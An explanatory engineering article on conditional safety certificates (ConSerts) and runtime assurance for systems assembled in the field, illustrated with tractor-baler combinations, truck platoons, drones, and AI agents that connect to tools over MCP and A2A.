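# Conditional safety certificates and runtime assurance for systems composed while running, from farm machines to AI agents

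## Safety assurance when a system is put together after approval

Safety assurance means showing, before a machine or program goes into use, that its risk is acceptable. For cars, aircraft, medical devices and farm machinery, engineers analyse a complete design and an assessor judges the result. Some systems, however, are put together only after that approval. A farmer buys a tractor from one manufacturer and a baler from another and couples them in the yard. An AI agent, a program in which a language model picks the next action, finds a tool or another agent on a network and connects to it in the middle of a job. In these cases nobody has examined the combined system, though each part may have been examined separately.

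Researchers on embedded systems (computers built into machines) have worked on this problem for more than a decade. One of their solutions is the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, which Schneider and Trapp developed at a Fraunhofer institute in Kaiserslautern. It is a machine-readable certificate, issued in advance, that lists safety guarantees and the conditions that must hold at runtime (while the system is running) for them to apply. Engineers do most of the safety analysis beforehand, leaving only a small check for when systems connect. Whether this approach could work for AI agents depends on its assumptions, much of which come from ordinary safety engineering.

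### Hazards, requirements and safety cases

A round baler gathers cut hay or straw and presses it into bales. Some models also control the tractor that pulls them. The industry scheme for this is Tractor Implement Management (TIM), run by the Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF). An "implement" is any machine that a tractor pulls or carries. AEF's *Tractor Implement Management (TIM)* gives forward speed and the hydraulic valves as examples of what an implement may control, and Future Farming's *Growing number of brands get AEF TIM certification* adds starting, stopping and the choice between forward and reverse. According to *Round baler controls tractor*, a 2020 press release from the baler maker Krone, TIM stops the tractor when the bale chamber is full. The baler then wraps the bale in net, the rear door opens and the bale rolls out.

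A tractor moving off by itself while the rear door is open is a hazard. *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) follows the car industry's standard ISO 26262 in defining a hazard as a potential source of harm. It causes harm only when it coincides with a particular situation (someone is standing by the baler, pulling out a tangle of net) and a particular mode of operation (the baler is unloading). Engineers call that coincidence a hazardous event. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. To estimate the probability, car engineers ask how often the situation comes up and whether the driver could still prevent the harm after the system has failed, for instance by braking.

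Each relevant hazardous event leads to a safety requirement with two parts. The functional part states what the system must or must not do, for example that the tractor must not start moving while the rear door is open. The integrity level sets how rigorously engineers must implement and verify the functional part, and it rises with the risk. Farm machinery has its own scale of integrity levels, abbreviated AgPL, under the standard ISO 25119. TÜV NORD's *Agricultural and forestry machinery* lists independent assessment of products against that standard as a service.

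The engineers then look for causes. In Trapp's terms, a developer's mistake leaves a fault in the system, such as an uninitialised variable. When the program runs, the fault produces an error (the variable holds a wrong value), which may lead to a failure (a wrong command reaches the brakes or the transmission). The engineers choose countermeasures and then write a safety case, an argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each step from tests, analyses and other development work. The safety case is the basis for certification, the assessor's decision that the system may go into use.

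### One certificate, one configuration

Safety analysis assumes that engineers know what they are analysing. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic systems, developers must identify and evaluate every possible interaction between hardware and software, and consider every mode of operation of their own system and of each system that works with it. The underlying principle, which Trapp calls reasonable, is that one can certify only what one completely knows and understands. As Trapp reads it, the standard also prohibits a system from reconfiguring itself while it runs and from using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

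The resulting certificate usually covers one configuration, so the assessor has to review the system again if a part changes. In *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems*, Trapp and Schneider (2014) report that verification and certification make up 60 to 70 percent of development costs in avionics, and that recertifying an aircraft system after even a small change can cost as much as or more than the original certification.

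Conventional certification also assumes there is an integrator, a party that assembles the whole system and is responsible for its safety, such as a carmaker that buys brakes and steering from suppliers. The role exists because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Trapp gives the example of an electric car with a separate motor for each rear wheel. If the motors deliver different torques, the car turns without the driver steering. An analyst who examines each motor separately is unlikely to find this hazard, because it comes from the difference between their torques.

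Nobody has this role for the tractor and the baler. According to AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)*, the manufacturers alone are responsible for the safety of their products, and the foundation only provides a framework. Under the process described in AEF's *Future-proof communication between tractor and implement*, a machine has to pass a conformance test and meet current safety standards before it receives a digital certificate, which the manufacturer builds into it. AEF also runs a database in which a farmer can look up the functions that a given combination of tractor, terminal and implement supports. But the test covers one product at a time and the database covers only compatibility, so neither is a hazard analysis of this tractor with this baler.

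Assessing every combination would be impractical even in a modest market. With 40 tractor models, 60 implements and 5 terminals (the screens in the cab from which the driver operates the implement), there are 40 × 60 × 5 = 12,000 combinations. At one a week, which seems optimistic, one assessor would need about 230 years. Each new tractor model would add 300 combinations, and a software update to one terminal would mean reassessing 2,400. If three software versions of every product were in use at once, each factor would triple and the total would rise to 324,000.

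These numbers are invented, but real ones support the same conclusion. OEM Off-Highway's *AEF's Plugfest Sees Record Attendance* describes an event at which more than 150 people tested 64 terminals and task managers (programs that plan and record field work) in almost 1,000 combinations with implements. They were testing whether the products work together, which is much quicker than assessing safety. Industry can assess large numbers of variants when they all come from one product and the developers know in advance what they are. Trapp mentions engine control software from which developers derive more than a thousand variants a year, each with its own assessment.

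Assessing each product once would take only 40 + 60 + 5 = 105 assessments. Modular certification greatly reduces the work in this way, since each part carries its own certificate and the integrator combines them. But as Trapp and Schneider point out, a safety expert still has to assess the integrated system at the end, and there is no such expert in the farmyard.

### Systems that connect and adapt in use

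Trapp and Schneider call systems of this kind open adaptive systems. They are open because they connect to other systems while in use, and adaptive because they change their own configuration to suit, without a developer. The tractor and baler are a mild case, because the farmer couples them while they stand still. In one of Trapp's examples, cars approaching a crossroads connect to each other and determine the right of way among themselves. The cars have equal status, their makers did not know in advance which cars would meet, and no central computer has an overview of the group.

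Trapp requires connecting two systems at runtime to be as safe as integrating components during development, because the first corresponds to the second. Likewise, adapting a system at runtime corresponds to modifying it during development, after which engineers would analyse the impact and verify the changed parts again. People do most of that work today. If it is to happen in the field in seconds, the system needs some of the engineers' knowledge in a form that software can process.

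A model at runtime is a model of a system that is kept up to date while the system runs and that the system can reason over. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) describes the link between model and system as a causal connection that can run in two directions. In the descriptive direction, a change in the system changes the model. If the tractor's speed sensor fails, for example, the entry "speed sensor working" switches to false, and any conclusion that depended on it is no longer valid. In the prescriptive direction, a change in the model changes the system, so when software lowers the permitted speed in the model, the tractor slows down.

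Cheng and colleagues also see an advantage in waiting until runtime, because many things that are open during development have been settled by then. The software in the yard has to deal only with the combination in front of it, not the 12,000 that an engineer at the factory faces. However, software then has to do the checking, and somebody has to trust it. Trapp therefore advises having people do as much of the safety work as possible during development and moving only the necessary minimum into the machine.

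### Language-model agents and their protocols

A language model takes in text and produces text. If a user asks a language model on its own to resolve a scheduling conflict, it can only suggest steps for the user to carry out and report back on. The drawback, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that oversees several agent protocols, is that the model has incomplete information and infers the rest.

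An agent avoids this by running the model in a loop. Ordinary software called the host connects the model to tools and carries out its calls. The host gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description in everyday language and a specification of its inputs. The model outputs either an answer for the user or a tool call, which names a tool and fills in the inputs. If it outputs a call, the host executes it, appends the result to the text so far and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an answer. The model only proposes calls and never accesses the calendar directly, so conventional software can still refuse a call before it is carried out.

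The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how a host finds and calls tools. Its main development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month. Servers offer the tools, along with data and ready-made prompts. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, the host controls which connections exist, enforces security policies and withholds the full conversation from the servers. A server lists its current tools on request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows that list to change over time and lets the model discover and call tools without a user instruction for each one. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. The July 2026 version removed the opening handshake. According to the release post by Model Context Protocol (2026), each request is now self-contained,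 and asking for a server's capabilities beforehand is optional. The protocol therefore has no fixed moment for a safety check comparable to when the farmer couples the baler, so a developer who wants one has to build it into the host.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers the case where the other side is also an agent, with its own way of working. Google published it in April 2025, and Axios reported its move to the Agentic AI Foundation, alongside MCP, in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). An interaction begins with an agent card, a document in which an agent's operator sets out its skills, its address and how to log in. According to Jones and Blount's *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (2026), the client agent then reads the card, judges whether the remote agent suits the job and sends it a message. Longer work becomes a numbered task, which can report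 progress, pause for more information or authorisation, and deliver results. As Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), the client receives the card, a task number and the states that the task passes through, but nothing about the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

### A visit to a supplier

An employee might ask an office assistant built this way to arrange a visit to a supplier in another city for no more than 600 euros. The host connects to a calendar server over MCP, and the model picks two free days. The assistant then uses an email tool from a different company to agree on one of them with the supplier. It has no tool for booking travel, so it finds the card of a travel agent, which is also a program, and gives that agent the task over A2A. The travel agent chooses a train and a hotel and passes the payment to a fourth party, a payment service that the employee's company has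 never dealt with.

The example resembles the uses that the designers of these protocols have in mind. Jones and Blount describe a restaurant manager's agent that orders an urgent ingredient. It reads the stock list over MCP, negotiates with suppliers' agents over A2A, and uses two other protocols to check out and to prove that somebody authorised the purchase.

The assistant and its partners form an open adaptive system. The employee is in roughly the farmer's position but has less information. For tractors, one can at least write the number of possible combinations as a product. A2A prescribes no single registry of agents, so nobody can say how many travel agents there are to choose from. The travel agent's operator could also switch to another payment service without the assistant's host being notified.

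The vocabulary of safety engineering carries over fairly well. One hazard is a payment that the employee did not approve, and another is the disclosure of a confidential calendar entry to the travel agent. The harm is to money and privacy rather than injury or death. It can also occur without a malfunction, whereas functional safety as defined in ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. For example, if the travel agent is slow to confirm, the assistant might send the task to a second travel agent, and both might book. The company then pays twice even though each program's action was reasonable on its own, much as two working motors can together turn a car off course.

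A safety requirement to prevent this might be that the payments for the trip must not exceed 600 euros in total. The company that runs the assistant can test its own host before anyone uses it, but it cannot inspect the travel agent. The travel agent's operator knows how its program makes bookings but would not know about a second booking elsewhere. The payment service handles the actual sum but may never receive the limit. An assessor could have tested the tractor and baler together in a field, but this assembly did not exist until the employee made the request, and it may be gone within the hour. This raises the question of which safety claims about it anyone could establish, who could do so, and when.

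## How a conditional safety certificate works

In Schneider and Trapp's scheme, each manufacturer makes safety claims only about its own product, before selling it. The tractor manufacturer does not know which baler the farmer will buy, so it attaches conditions to its claims. For example, a ConSert for the tractor might include the claim that the tractor will never accelerate without a command, provided that both speed sensors are working. When the farmer couples the machines, software in each of them checks the conditions to produce a safety claim about that tractor with that baler.

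A guarantee is an assurance that the service a component provides to others meets a safety requirement. A demand is a safety requirement that the component needs another component to meet. Runtime evidence is the yes-or-no result of a check made while the system runs, such as a sensor's self-test. In a ConSert, a guarantee holds if the demands and runtime evidence linked to it hold.

Ordinary modular certificates also contain guarantees and demands, but only one fixed set of each. Trapp argues that this works because an integrator sets the rules for all the suppliers, so that their parts fit together. Without an integrator, sets that different companies wrote independently are unlikely to match. If the baler needs speed control at integrity level AgPL d and the tractor offers only the less strict AgPL c, a fixed certificate provides no guarantee for the pair. A ConSert contains several ranked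 guarantees, each with its own conditions, so the same two machines might still qualify for a weaker guarantee and a more limited kind of operation. This makes more work for the assessors, who have to examine every variant in advance.

### Services and failure modes

A demand can match a guarantee only if both manufacturers describe the same thing in the same terms. Trapp therefore assumes that the industry has a common catalogue of service types. A catalogue is easier to create for farm machinery because the ISOBUS standard already specifies how tractors and implements communicate. One service in the catalogue might be the acceleration command that an implement sends to the tractor. The tractor's ConSert can contain the demand that the implement rule out excessive commands, and the tractor's software checks that this demand is met before giving the implement access to the acceleration function.

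Engineers work out what "safe" means for a service by going through its possible failures with a list of guide words. EMC2's *WP6*, from a European research project on embedded systems, applies two such words to the tractor's hydraulic valves during baling. "Omission" means no oil flows when the baler needs it, perhaps because a sensor or the communication has failed. "Commission" means oil flows when nobody wants it. Trapp's general list of failure modes adds wrong values and wrong timing.

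Each failure mode has a corresponding safety property, which states that the service is free of that failure. The property can include a tolerance. In Trapp's example, an acceleration command counts as correct if it is within 0.5 m/s² of the intended value, so if the intended acceleration is 1.0 m/s², a command of 1.4 m/s² is acceptable and one of 1.6 m/s² is a failure. The property also has an integrity level, which expresses how much confidence one can have in it.

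After this preparation, matching is a simple comparison. *Overture*, the start of an online book from Fraunhofer IESE, where ConSerts originated, sets out the rules. The service types must be identical. For numerical properties, one range must contain the other, and which one depends on the quantity. If a robot demands a data connection with a delay of at most 5 milliseconds, a guarantee of 0 to 3 milliseconds is enough because it lies within the demanded range. If the robot demands at least 0.5 seconds of warning before a person can reach it, the guarantee must cover the whole range from 0 to 0.5 seconds and may go beyond it.

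### One Boolean function per guarantee

For every guarantee, the certificate contains a function f: {0, 1}ᵏ → {0, 1}. Each of the k inputs stands for a demand or a piece of runtime evidence. A demand's input is 1 if a connected component offers a matching guarantee, and a piece of runtime evidence's input is 1 if its check succeeds. If the function yields 1, the certified component may give the guarantee.

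Trapp writes the function as a tuple (D, R, O, g, E), where D is the set of demands, R the runtime evidence, O the logical operators, g the guarantee and E the connections between them. Engineers draw it as a directed acyclic graph, whose connections have a direction and never form a loop. The demands and runtime evidence at the bottom feed into AND and OR gates, which lead up to the single guarantee at the top. One input can feed several gates.

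The online book contains a small example for a robot that shares its workspace with people. The guarantee concerns the outer zone around the robot, and its function is

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃.

Here x₁ means that the outer zone is empty, x₂ that a detected object is approaching at no more than 2 m/s, and x₃ that a health and safety engineer has approved the installation. Three of the eight input combinations yield the guarantee. No sensor can supply x₃, so runtime evidence may also come from a person.

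Because the gates are restricted to AND and OR, changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the result from 1 to 0. It is therefore safe to count a missing measurement as 0, as the program code in the book does. The component may lose a guarantee it could have given, but it cannot gain one it should not have. Trapp notes that other kinds of gate would be possible. With a NOT gate, however, counting a missing measurement as 0 could wrongly make a guarantee true.

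The certificate also includes an invariant, a set of conditions shared by every guarantee except the default one. The default guarantee holds whatever happens, so it is weak. Trapp assigns certificates to configurations rather than to components. A baler that can work with or without an additional sensor has two configurations, so it needs two ConSerts.

### A certificate for the round baler

*Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015) proposes a broader digital record of a component's dependability and develops the baler example from the manufacturer's point of view. A scanner on the front of the tractor measures the position and volume of the swath, the row of cut hay on the ground. The baling application, a program on the baler, uses this data to control the tractor's speed and steering.

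Schneider and colleagues assume a convention among the manufacturers in place of an integrator. Under this convention, the application's manufacturer is responsible for the entire automated system while the application is running. The baler manufacturer then analyses what could go wrong with any tractor that offers the standard services. Hazards during baling include the tractor accelerating or steering by itself. At standstill, it might accelerate by itself or switch on the power take-off, the rotating shaft that drives the baler.

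For unintended acceleration at standstill, the engineers assume that the injury could be life-threatening and that nobody could prevent it once the failure occurs. The required integrity level then depends on how often people are exposed. Near housing, Schneider and colleagues assume bystanders are at risk for 1 to 10 percent of operating time, which requires AgPL d. Elsewhere they assume 0.1 to 1 percent, and AgPL c is sufficient.

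A certificate without conditions would have to require AgPL d everywhere, because the manufacturer cannot know where the farmer will work. With a ConSert, the baler can use its GPS position and a map to tell the two situations apart. Schneider and colleagues use this distinction to define three guarantee levels. The following table shows a simplified version of such a certificate, with conditions adapted from Trapp's version of the example.

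| Guarantee level | Conditions | Permitted operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (high) | Tractor guarantees speed control at AgPL d; steering, power take-off and swath scanner meet their requirements; standstill lock works | Full automation everywhere |
| 2 (medium) | Tractor guarantees speed control at AgPL c; steering, power take-off and swath scanner meet their requirements; standstill lock works; position is away from housing | Full automation away from housing |
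| 3 (default) | None | No automated steering and no automatic start from standstill |

The standstill lock is a safety function that prevents the machine from starting to move by itself. Levels 1 and 2 also require the invariant, which in Trapp's example is that both machines currently comply with ISOBUS, the baler has passed a self-check, and a separate test has confirmed that the two machines can work together.

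In the machine-readable certificate, a guarantee is a short line of text. Schneider and colleagues give this one for the highest level:

`TIMBalingSwSc(1): AgPL = b, SelfAcc{,Standstill}.AgPL = d, LateAcc{30s,Standstill}.AgPL = d`

The name at the beginning is that of the service, baling under Tractor Implement Management with a swath scanner, and the number in brackets is its rank, with 1 as the best. "AgPL = b" is shorthand for assigning level b to all safety properties of the service. The rest of the line sets stricter levels for individual properties. For instance, protection against self-acceleration at standstill has level d, as does protection against late acceleration, which has a parameter of 30 seconds. The industry's standard would have to define all these names and parameters.

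Trapp requires engineers to certify runtime evidence to the integrity level of the guarantee it supports. The GPS receiver and the map otherwise only help with navigation, but using them as runtime evidence would make them safety equipment. If the map were out of date and omitted new houses next to the field, the certificate would permit full automation where it should not. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the location check must itself be safe and assume, for the example, that it can be.

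### Who writes and issues it

According to Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts*, engineers assess each system largely in the classical way. The process differs when the cause of a hazard lies outside the product, such as when a tractor sends a baler the wrong speed signal. The baler's engineers can then build in a mechanism that detects and tolerates the wrong signal, or write a demand that the tractor's manufacturer has to meet. Writing a demand saves work on the baler but reduces the number of tractors the baler can work with.

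The result is a safety case (called an assurance case in the online book) that stops at certain points. The book describes how to turn it into a ConSert almost mechanically. The claim at the top becomes a guarantee. Where the argument depends on another system providing a service with certain properties, the engineers insert a demand. Facts that they can establish only once the system is running become runtime evidence. A step that needs all of its supporting points becomes an AND gate, and a step that needs only one becomes an OR gate.

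Safety experts, an independent organisation or an authorised body then check the argument by hand before issuing the certificate. They expect evidence for every guarantee and full documentation, including the demands and what follows from them. For the baler, they have to be convinced that the conditions in each row of the table are sufficient for the guarantee in that row. This is harder than assessing one fixed configuration, but each product still needs only one assessment.

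### Evaluation from the leaves to the root

The evaluation begins with the leaves of the hierarchy, the components that need nothing from the others. Their guarantees pass upwards to the components that depend on them, until they reach the root, the application the farmer wants to use. In the simplified example, the tractor and the swath scanner are leaves and the baling application is the root.

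Each component's software first evaluates the invariant, then the functions for the guarantees, starting with the best guarantee. It stops at the first function that yields 1 and passes the corresponding guarantee upwards. If the invariant or all of the functions yield 0, only the default guarantee remains.

Suppose the farmer couples the machines in a field beside a village and starts the application from the terminal in the cab. The tractor's software checks its own runtime evidence, finds that both speed sensors work, and offers speed control at AgPL d. Its steering and power take-off also qualify. The scanner passes its self-test and guarantees the position of the swath. The application's software matches each of its demands for level 1 with a guarantee from the tractor or the scanner, and confirms that the standstill lock works. All three parts of the invariant at the root therefore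 hold. With all its inputs at 1, the function yields 1, and the farmer may start full automation. The software does not evaluate level 2.

Halfway down the field, one of the tractor's speed sensors fails. The tractor can no longer guarantee speed control at AgPL d, but suppose its certificate contains a second guarantee, at AgPL c, that needs only one sensor. The tractor's software passes this weaker guarantee upwards. The demand for AgPL d at the root is no longer met, so level 1 yields 0. The weaker guarantee is enough for level 2, and the other conditions are met except the location check, which yields 0 because the field is beside a village. Only the default guarantee is left, so the farmer has to steer. In a remote field, the location check would have yielded 1, and the baler could have continued under level 2 with the same broken sensor.

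According to Trapp, a system whose remaining guarantees are too weak typically switches to a safe state, such as standstill, or continues with reduced functions. The certificate only indicates that the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers have to design the transition separately, and its speed matters for a tractor moving under automatic control.

The monitoring software described in the online book keeps the last few results of each check and uses the majority, so that one faulty reading does not stop the machine. If it keeps three results, it registers a real failure at the second bad reading. At ten readings a second, this can be up to 0.2 seconds after the failure, in which time a tractor travelling at 12 km/h covers about 67 centimetres. The engineers must allow for this distance in their analysis.

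Some checks can run less often than this. Trapp suggests monitoring some runtime evidence continuously and repeating other checks only when the structure of the system changes. Fraunhofer IESE similarly distinguishes composition time, when software checks whether the certificates are compatible in principle, from evaluation time, when it checks whether the conditions currently hold. A tractor with no guarantee for automatic steering fails at composition time. A tractor that has the guarantee but a broken steering sensor passes that first check, then fails at evaluation time until somebody repairs the sensor.

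### Why certified parts still need runtime evidence

Even when every component has a certificate and every demand has a matching guarantee, some properties still need to be checked because they depend on how the components work together. For example, each machine may send its messages on time when it has the data connection to itself, but the connection may be too slow for all of them together. No manufacturer can check this in advance, because it depends on what else the farmer connects.

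Trapp divides runtime evidence according to where the information comes from. A single device can check for itself whether it has enough computing resources, whether its safety functions still work, and what is happening around it. In one of his examples, a sensor measures how attentive the tractor driver is, so that the permitted acceleration can depend on the result. Other checks need several devices to cooperate, such as testing a safety function split between tractor and baler, or confirming that an accredited body issued each machine's certificate. Manufacturers can design checks within their own device fairly freely, but checks across devices need a common standard.

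The most elaborate check in Trapp's account concerns independence. Suppose the baler must confirm that the tractor is standing still before the rear door opens. Its software compares two speed signals, one from the tractor's wheel sensor and one from the terminal in the cab, which calculates speed from GPS. If each signal wrongly shows a standstill once in 1,000 cases and the two errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million cases. Now suppose that the terminal switches to the tractor's wheel sensor whenever GPS reception is poor. A single fault in that sensor then makes both signals wrong, and the risk is back to about one in 1,000, even though the tractor and terminal may each be working exactly as certified.

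To detect this, each component carries a dependency matrix, a table showing which other services each of its services relies on. The baler's software sends a request to the providers of both speed signals. Each provider looks up its own dependencies and forwards the request to any external services it uses, which do the same. When there are no further dependencies, the collected names return to the baler as two lists, called traces. With good GPS reception, they might be:

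- tractor.speed, tractor.wheel_sensor
- terminal.speed, terminal.gps

The lists have no element in common, so the evidence is true. If the terminal has switched to the wheel sensor, the software finds tractor.wheel_sensor in both lists. The evidence then becomes false, as does any guarantee that requires it.

The check depends on complete tables and unique names. It would probably miss a programming error shared by two speed sensors from the same supplier, because the sensors would appear under different names and neither would depend on the other. Engineers would have to rule out such common causes another way, for example by making different sensor technologies a condition of the certificate.

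### What the software decides and what people have already decided

*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) names two tasks that ConSerts leave to runtime: matching the safety interfaces and monitoring the runtime evidence. The doctoral thesis *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014) interprets the result of this runtime evaluation as a safety certificate for the assembled system, which the system can use to decide for itself whether it is currently safe to run.

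The software only selects one of the guarantees that people wrote in advance, so a ConSert can be no better than the hazard analysis behind it. The software does not look for new hazards, reconsider how severe an injury would be, or check whether the conditions are sufficient. If the baler's engineers had overlooked that someone might climb onto the machine while it is standing still, the evaluation would still yield level 1. The machine would then be unsafe even if all the inputs were correct and the logic had no errors.

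Reich and colleagues give a case in which one can see the division of labour in an equation. Two trucks drive in a platoon, the second following the first automatically at a short distance to save fuel. The hazard is that the distance becomes too short to stop safely. Reich and colleagues point out that this hazard cannot even be defined for one truck alone, so the engineers have to analyse the platoon as a whole before they can divide the requirements between the vehicles. For the safe distance d, they use a published formula:

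d = v_F·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_F + a·ρ)² / (2·b_F) − v_L² / (2·b_L)

The follower's speed is v_F and the leader's is v_L. The follower's reaction time is ρ, during which it might still be accelerating at a. The follower then brakes at a rate of at least b_F, and the leader brakes at a rate of at most b_L. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last subtracts the leader's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

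The reaction time depends partly on the radio link between the trucks, which rain can impair. If both trucks are travelling at 22 m/s (about 80 km/h), with a = 1 m/s², b_F = 5 m/s² and b_L = 6 m/s², the safe distance is about 11 metres for a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and about 21 metres for 0.5 seconds. A certificate without conditions would have to be based on the slower reaction at all times, so the trucks would lose much of the fuel saving. A ConSert could contain one guarantee for a good link and another for a poor one.

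In both cases the trucks rely on the engineers for the formula, the braking values and the claim that a certain signal quality ensures a certain reaction time. While driving, the trucks add the information that the link is currently good. Reich and colleagues see the main benefit of this as having to prepare the system for the worst case in its current situation rather than in all situations.

### Implementations and trials

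Fraunhofer IESE has developed tools for the whole process. Engineers draw a ConSert in safeTbox, and a second program, conserts-rs, checks whether several certificates fit together and generates the monitoring software in Rust. *Live in ConSerts* (Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos, 2021) introduced this code generation and showed that it was feasible in a manufacturing case with a robot.

The online book describes a similar case in detail. A robot takes parts out of boxes on a workbench while a person brings and removes boxes, and the main hazard is a collision with the robot's arm. The robot can work at several speeds and takes longer to stop when it moves faster, so each speed has a demand for a minimum time before a person can reach the arm. A laser scanner monitoring the surrounding area provides the corresponding guarantee.

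The time the scanner can guarantee depends on the depth of its zone and how fast a person approaches, which the book assumes is 1.6 m/s. Suppose a scan takes 30 milliseconds, the scanner evaluates two scans before it reports a person, and processing takes another 35 milliseconds. The person covers about 15 centimetres in these 95 milliseconds. The calculation also allows for someone reaching forward over the scanner's beam, which adds 108 centimetres if the scanner is 30 centimetres above the floor. Another 10 centimetres for measurement errors, an invented value, brings the total to 133 centimetres. If the zone is 250 centimetres deep, 117 centimetres are left, so the scanner can guarantee 0.73 seconds, the time the person takes to cover that distance.

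If the scanner instead evaluates 16 scans before reporting, the remaining time falls to 0.31 seconds. A robot that needs half a second to stop from full speed could run at full speed with the first setting but would have to slow down with the second. In the complete example, network delays reduce the guaranteed time further. An engineer must also approve the installation, because the calculation does not hold if someone can reach the robot from a side the scanner does not cover.

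Fraunhofer IESE measured how the monitoring software's computing time and program size change with the number of pieces of runtime evidence. The test ran on a small 64 MHz processor with 256 kilobytes of working memory, comparable in speed and memory to the chips in safety-critical products. It used the worst case, in which all the evidence is false and feeds into an OR gate, so the program has to evaluate every input. The generated code has about 150 fixed lines plus about 10 for each element of the ConSert. A certificate with 30 elements would come to roughly 450 lines. A person can still review that much code by hand, which matters because the monitoring software is part of the safety argument.

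Fraunhofer IESE could not yet validate the compiler, which translates the Rust code into machine instructions, and the demonstration used a version of the Robot Operating System that is not permitted in safety-critical applications. Users of conserts-rs must also add components in the right order, because a component's demands can be matched only with the guarantees of components already added. A factory engineer can manage this, but a farmer should not have to. The 2014 thesis also concluded that the approach was feasible but that its validation revealed limitations.

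*Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent trial with search-and-rescue drones, which used a hierarchy of ConSerts to combine the results of several monitoring programs. The lower-level certificates cover the ways a drone can determine its position. The best guarantee is an accuracy better than 0.5 metres. The guarantee is 0.75 metres if the drone has to rely on its neighbours to locate it, and 1 metre if it navigates by vision. Another component estimates the reliability of the propulsion, communication and energy supply as high, medium or low.

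Each drone's ConSert uses these inputs to determine whether the drone can continue, and perhaps take over additional tasks, or must hold its position, return to base or make an emergency landing. A further level combines the results from all the drones to determine whether the mission can go ahead as planned, whether the remaining drones must redistribute some tasks, or whether they can no longer complete the mission.

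Nikolaou and colleagues tested the system in the field and in simulation. They report an availability of 91 percent and an accuracy of 99.8 percent for the search-and-rescue algorithm. These results are for the whole platform, which also includes attack detection and a method for drones to locate each other when GPS fails, so they do not isolate the contribution of the ConSerts. They also do not show how often the certificates were wrong, meaning how often a drone's ConSert guaranteed an accuracy of 0.5 metres when the drone's actual error was larger.

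## Other ways to move assurance to runtime

ConSerts leave two small jobs to runtime: matching guarantees with demands and checking runtime evidence. Other methods move different parts of the safety work to runtime, sometimes much larger ones. They differ in how much trust they require in the software that does this work, and in how they treat a component that nobody examined beforehand.

### Just-in-time certification

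The idea is older than ConSerts. Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, starts from aircraft computers that several programs share. A configuration file, which can be 50,000 lines long, determines how much memory and computing time each program gets and which programs may exchange data. An error in it could disable many functions at once, and there are too many possible files to test them all. But a given aircraft needs only one, so Rushby proposes that software check that file against the requirements when the system loads it. Only automated calculations can move to runtime this way. Anything that needs human judgement still has to happen beforehand.

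The same reasoning applies to monitors. Suppose a non-critical program, such as a logging program, uses a critical resource, such as the data connection that also carries speed commands. The program must follow a protocol, such as waiting for permission before it sends. Engineers could prove in advance that it always does, or they could generate a monitor from the formal description of the protocol to block any message that breaks the rules. With the monitor, the logging program could change without renewed approval, as long as the description and the monitor stay the same.

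Rushby wants components that first meet at runtime to each publish a model of their behaviour and of what they need to operate safely. Software would use these models to check the interaction or to generate a monitor for it. The models therefore have to be accurate, but a faulty component might publish a wrong one. One remedy is to accept models only from components certified to publish accurate models even as the components degrade. Another is to compare redundant sources. Suppose three sensors report the tractor's speed as 11.8 to 12.2, 12.0 to 12.6 and 3.0 to 3.4 km/h, and at most one of them is faulty. The true speed must lie in at least two of the intervals, so it is between 12.0 and 12.2 km/h. In general, 2f + 1 sensors can tolerate f faulty ones. Redundancy helps less with a newly connected baler, because there is usually only one source for its model.

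Components can also affect each other outside their data connection. Rushby's example is a jet engine with a thrust reverser. If the engine delivers more than idle thrust while the reverser's doors are unlatched, it could blow them off. The reverser's controller therefore has to request idle thrust from the engine's controller, but nobody could discover this requirement by studying the messages between the two. The published models would also have to include the physical equipment.

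Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, asks what a monitor should look for. Certified aircraft software nearly always meets its detailed requirements, so monitoring those reveals little. The assumptions in the safety case are a better source. Rushby writes the case as a theorem,

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R,

meaning that system S satisfies requirement R if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. Software can then monitor some of the assumptions, but not all. In 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth made wild movements after its air data unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure assumed at most one. A direct check of that assumption would not have been feasible, because software cannot always tell that a sensor is faulty.

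Monitoring also works only for properties of the form "nothing bad happens". In the same year, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because a computer's commands never reached the fuel pumps, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. If the requirement is only that the pumps run eventually, a monitor can never detect a violation, because they might still run later. It can if the pumps must run at least once an hour. For the same reason, the office assistant's host would need a deadline, such as ten minutes, to monitor whether the travel agent confirms a booking.

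### A ladder of runtime assurance

Trapp and Schneider order the options according to which product of the safety process becomes a model at runtime. They start with the certificate, which comes last in that process, and work backwards. With each further step, the software must do work that more experienced people do today. The baler examples in the table are invented.

| What moves to runtime | What the software may do without people | Example |
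| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety certificate | Select a guarantee that people have approved | A speed sensor fails and the baler falls back to a weaker guarantee |
| Safety case | Select another argument and repeat prescribed checks | The baler calculates speed from GPS instead and repeats the engineers' accuracy test |
| Verification and validation | Devise new tests | The baler tests a method of estimating speed that no engineer foresaw |
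| Hazard and risk analysis | Identify new hazards and change the safety requirements | The baler works with a drone, which nobody considered during development |

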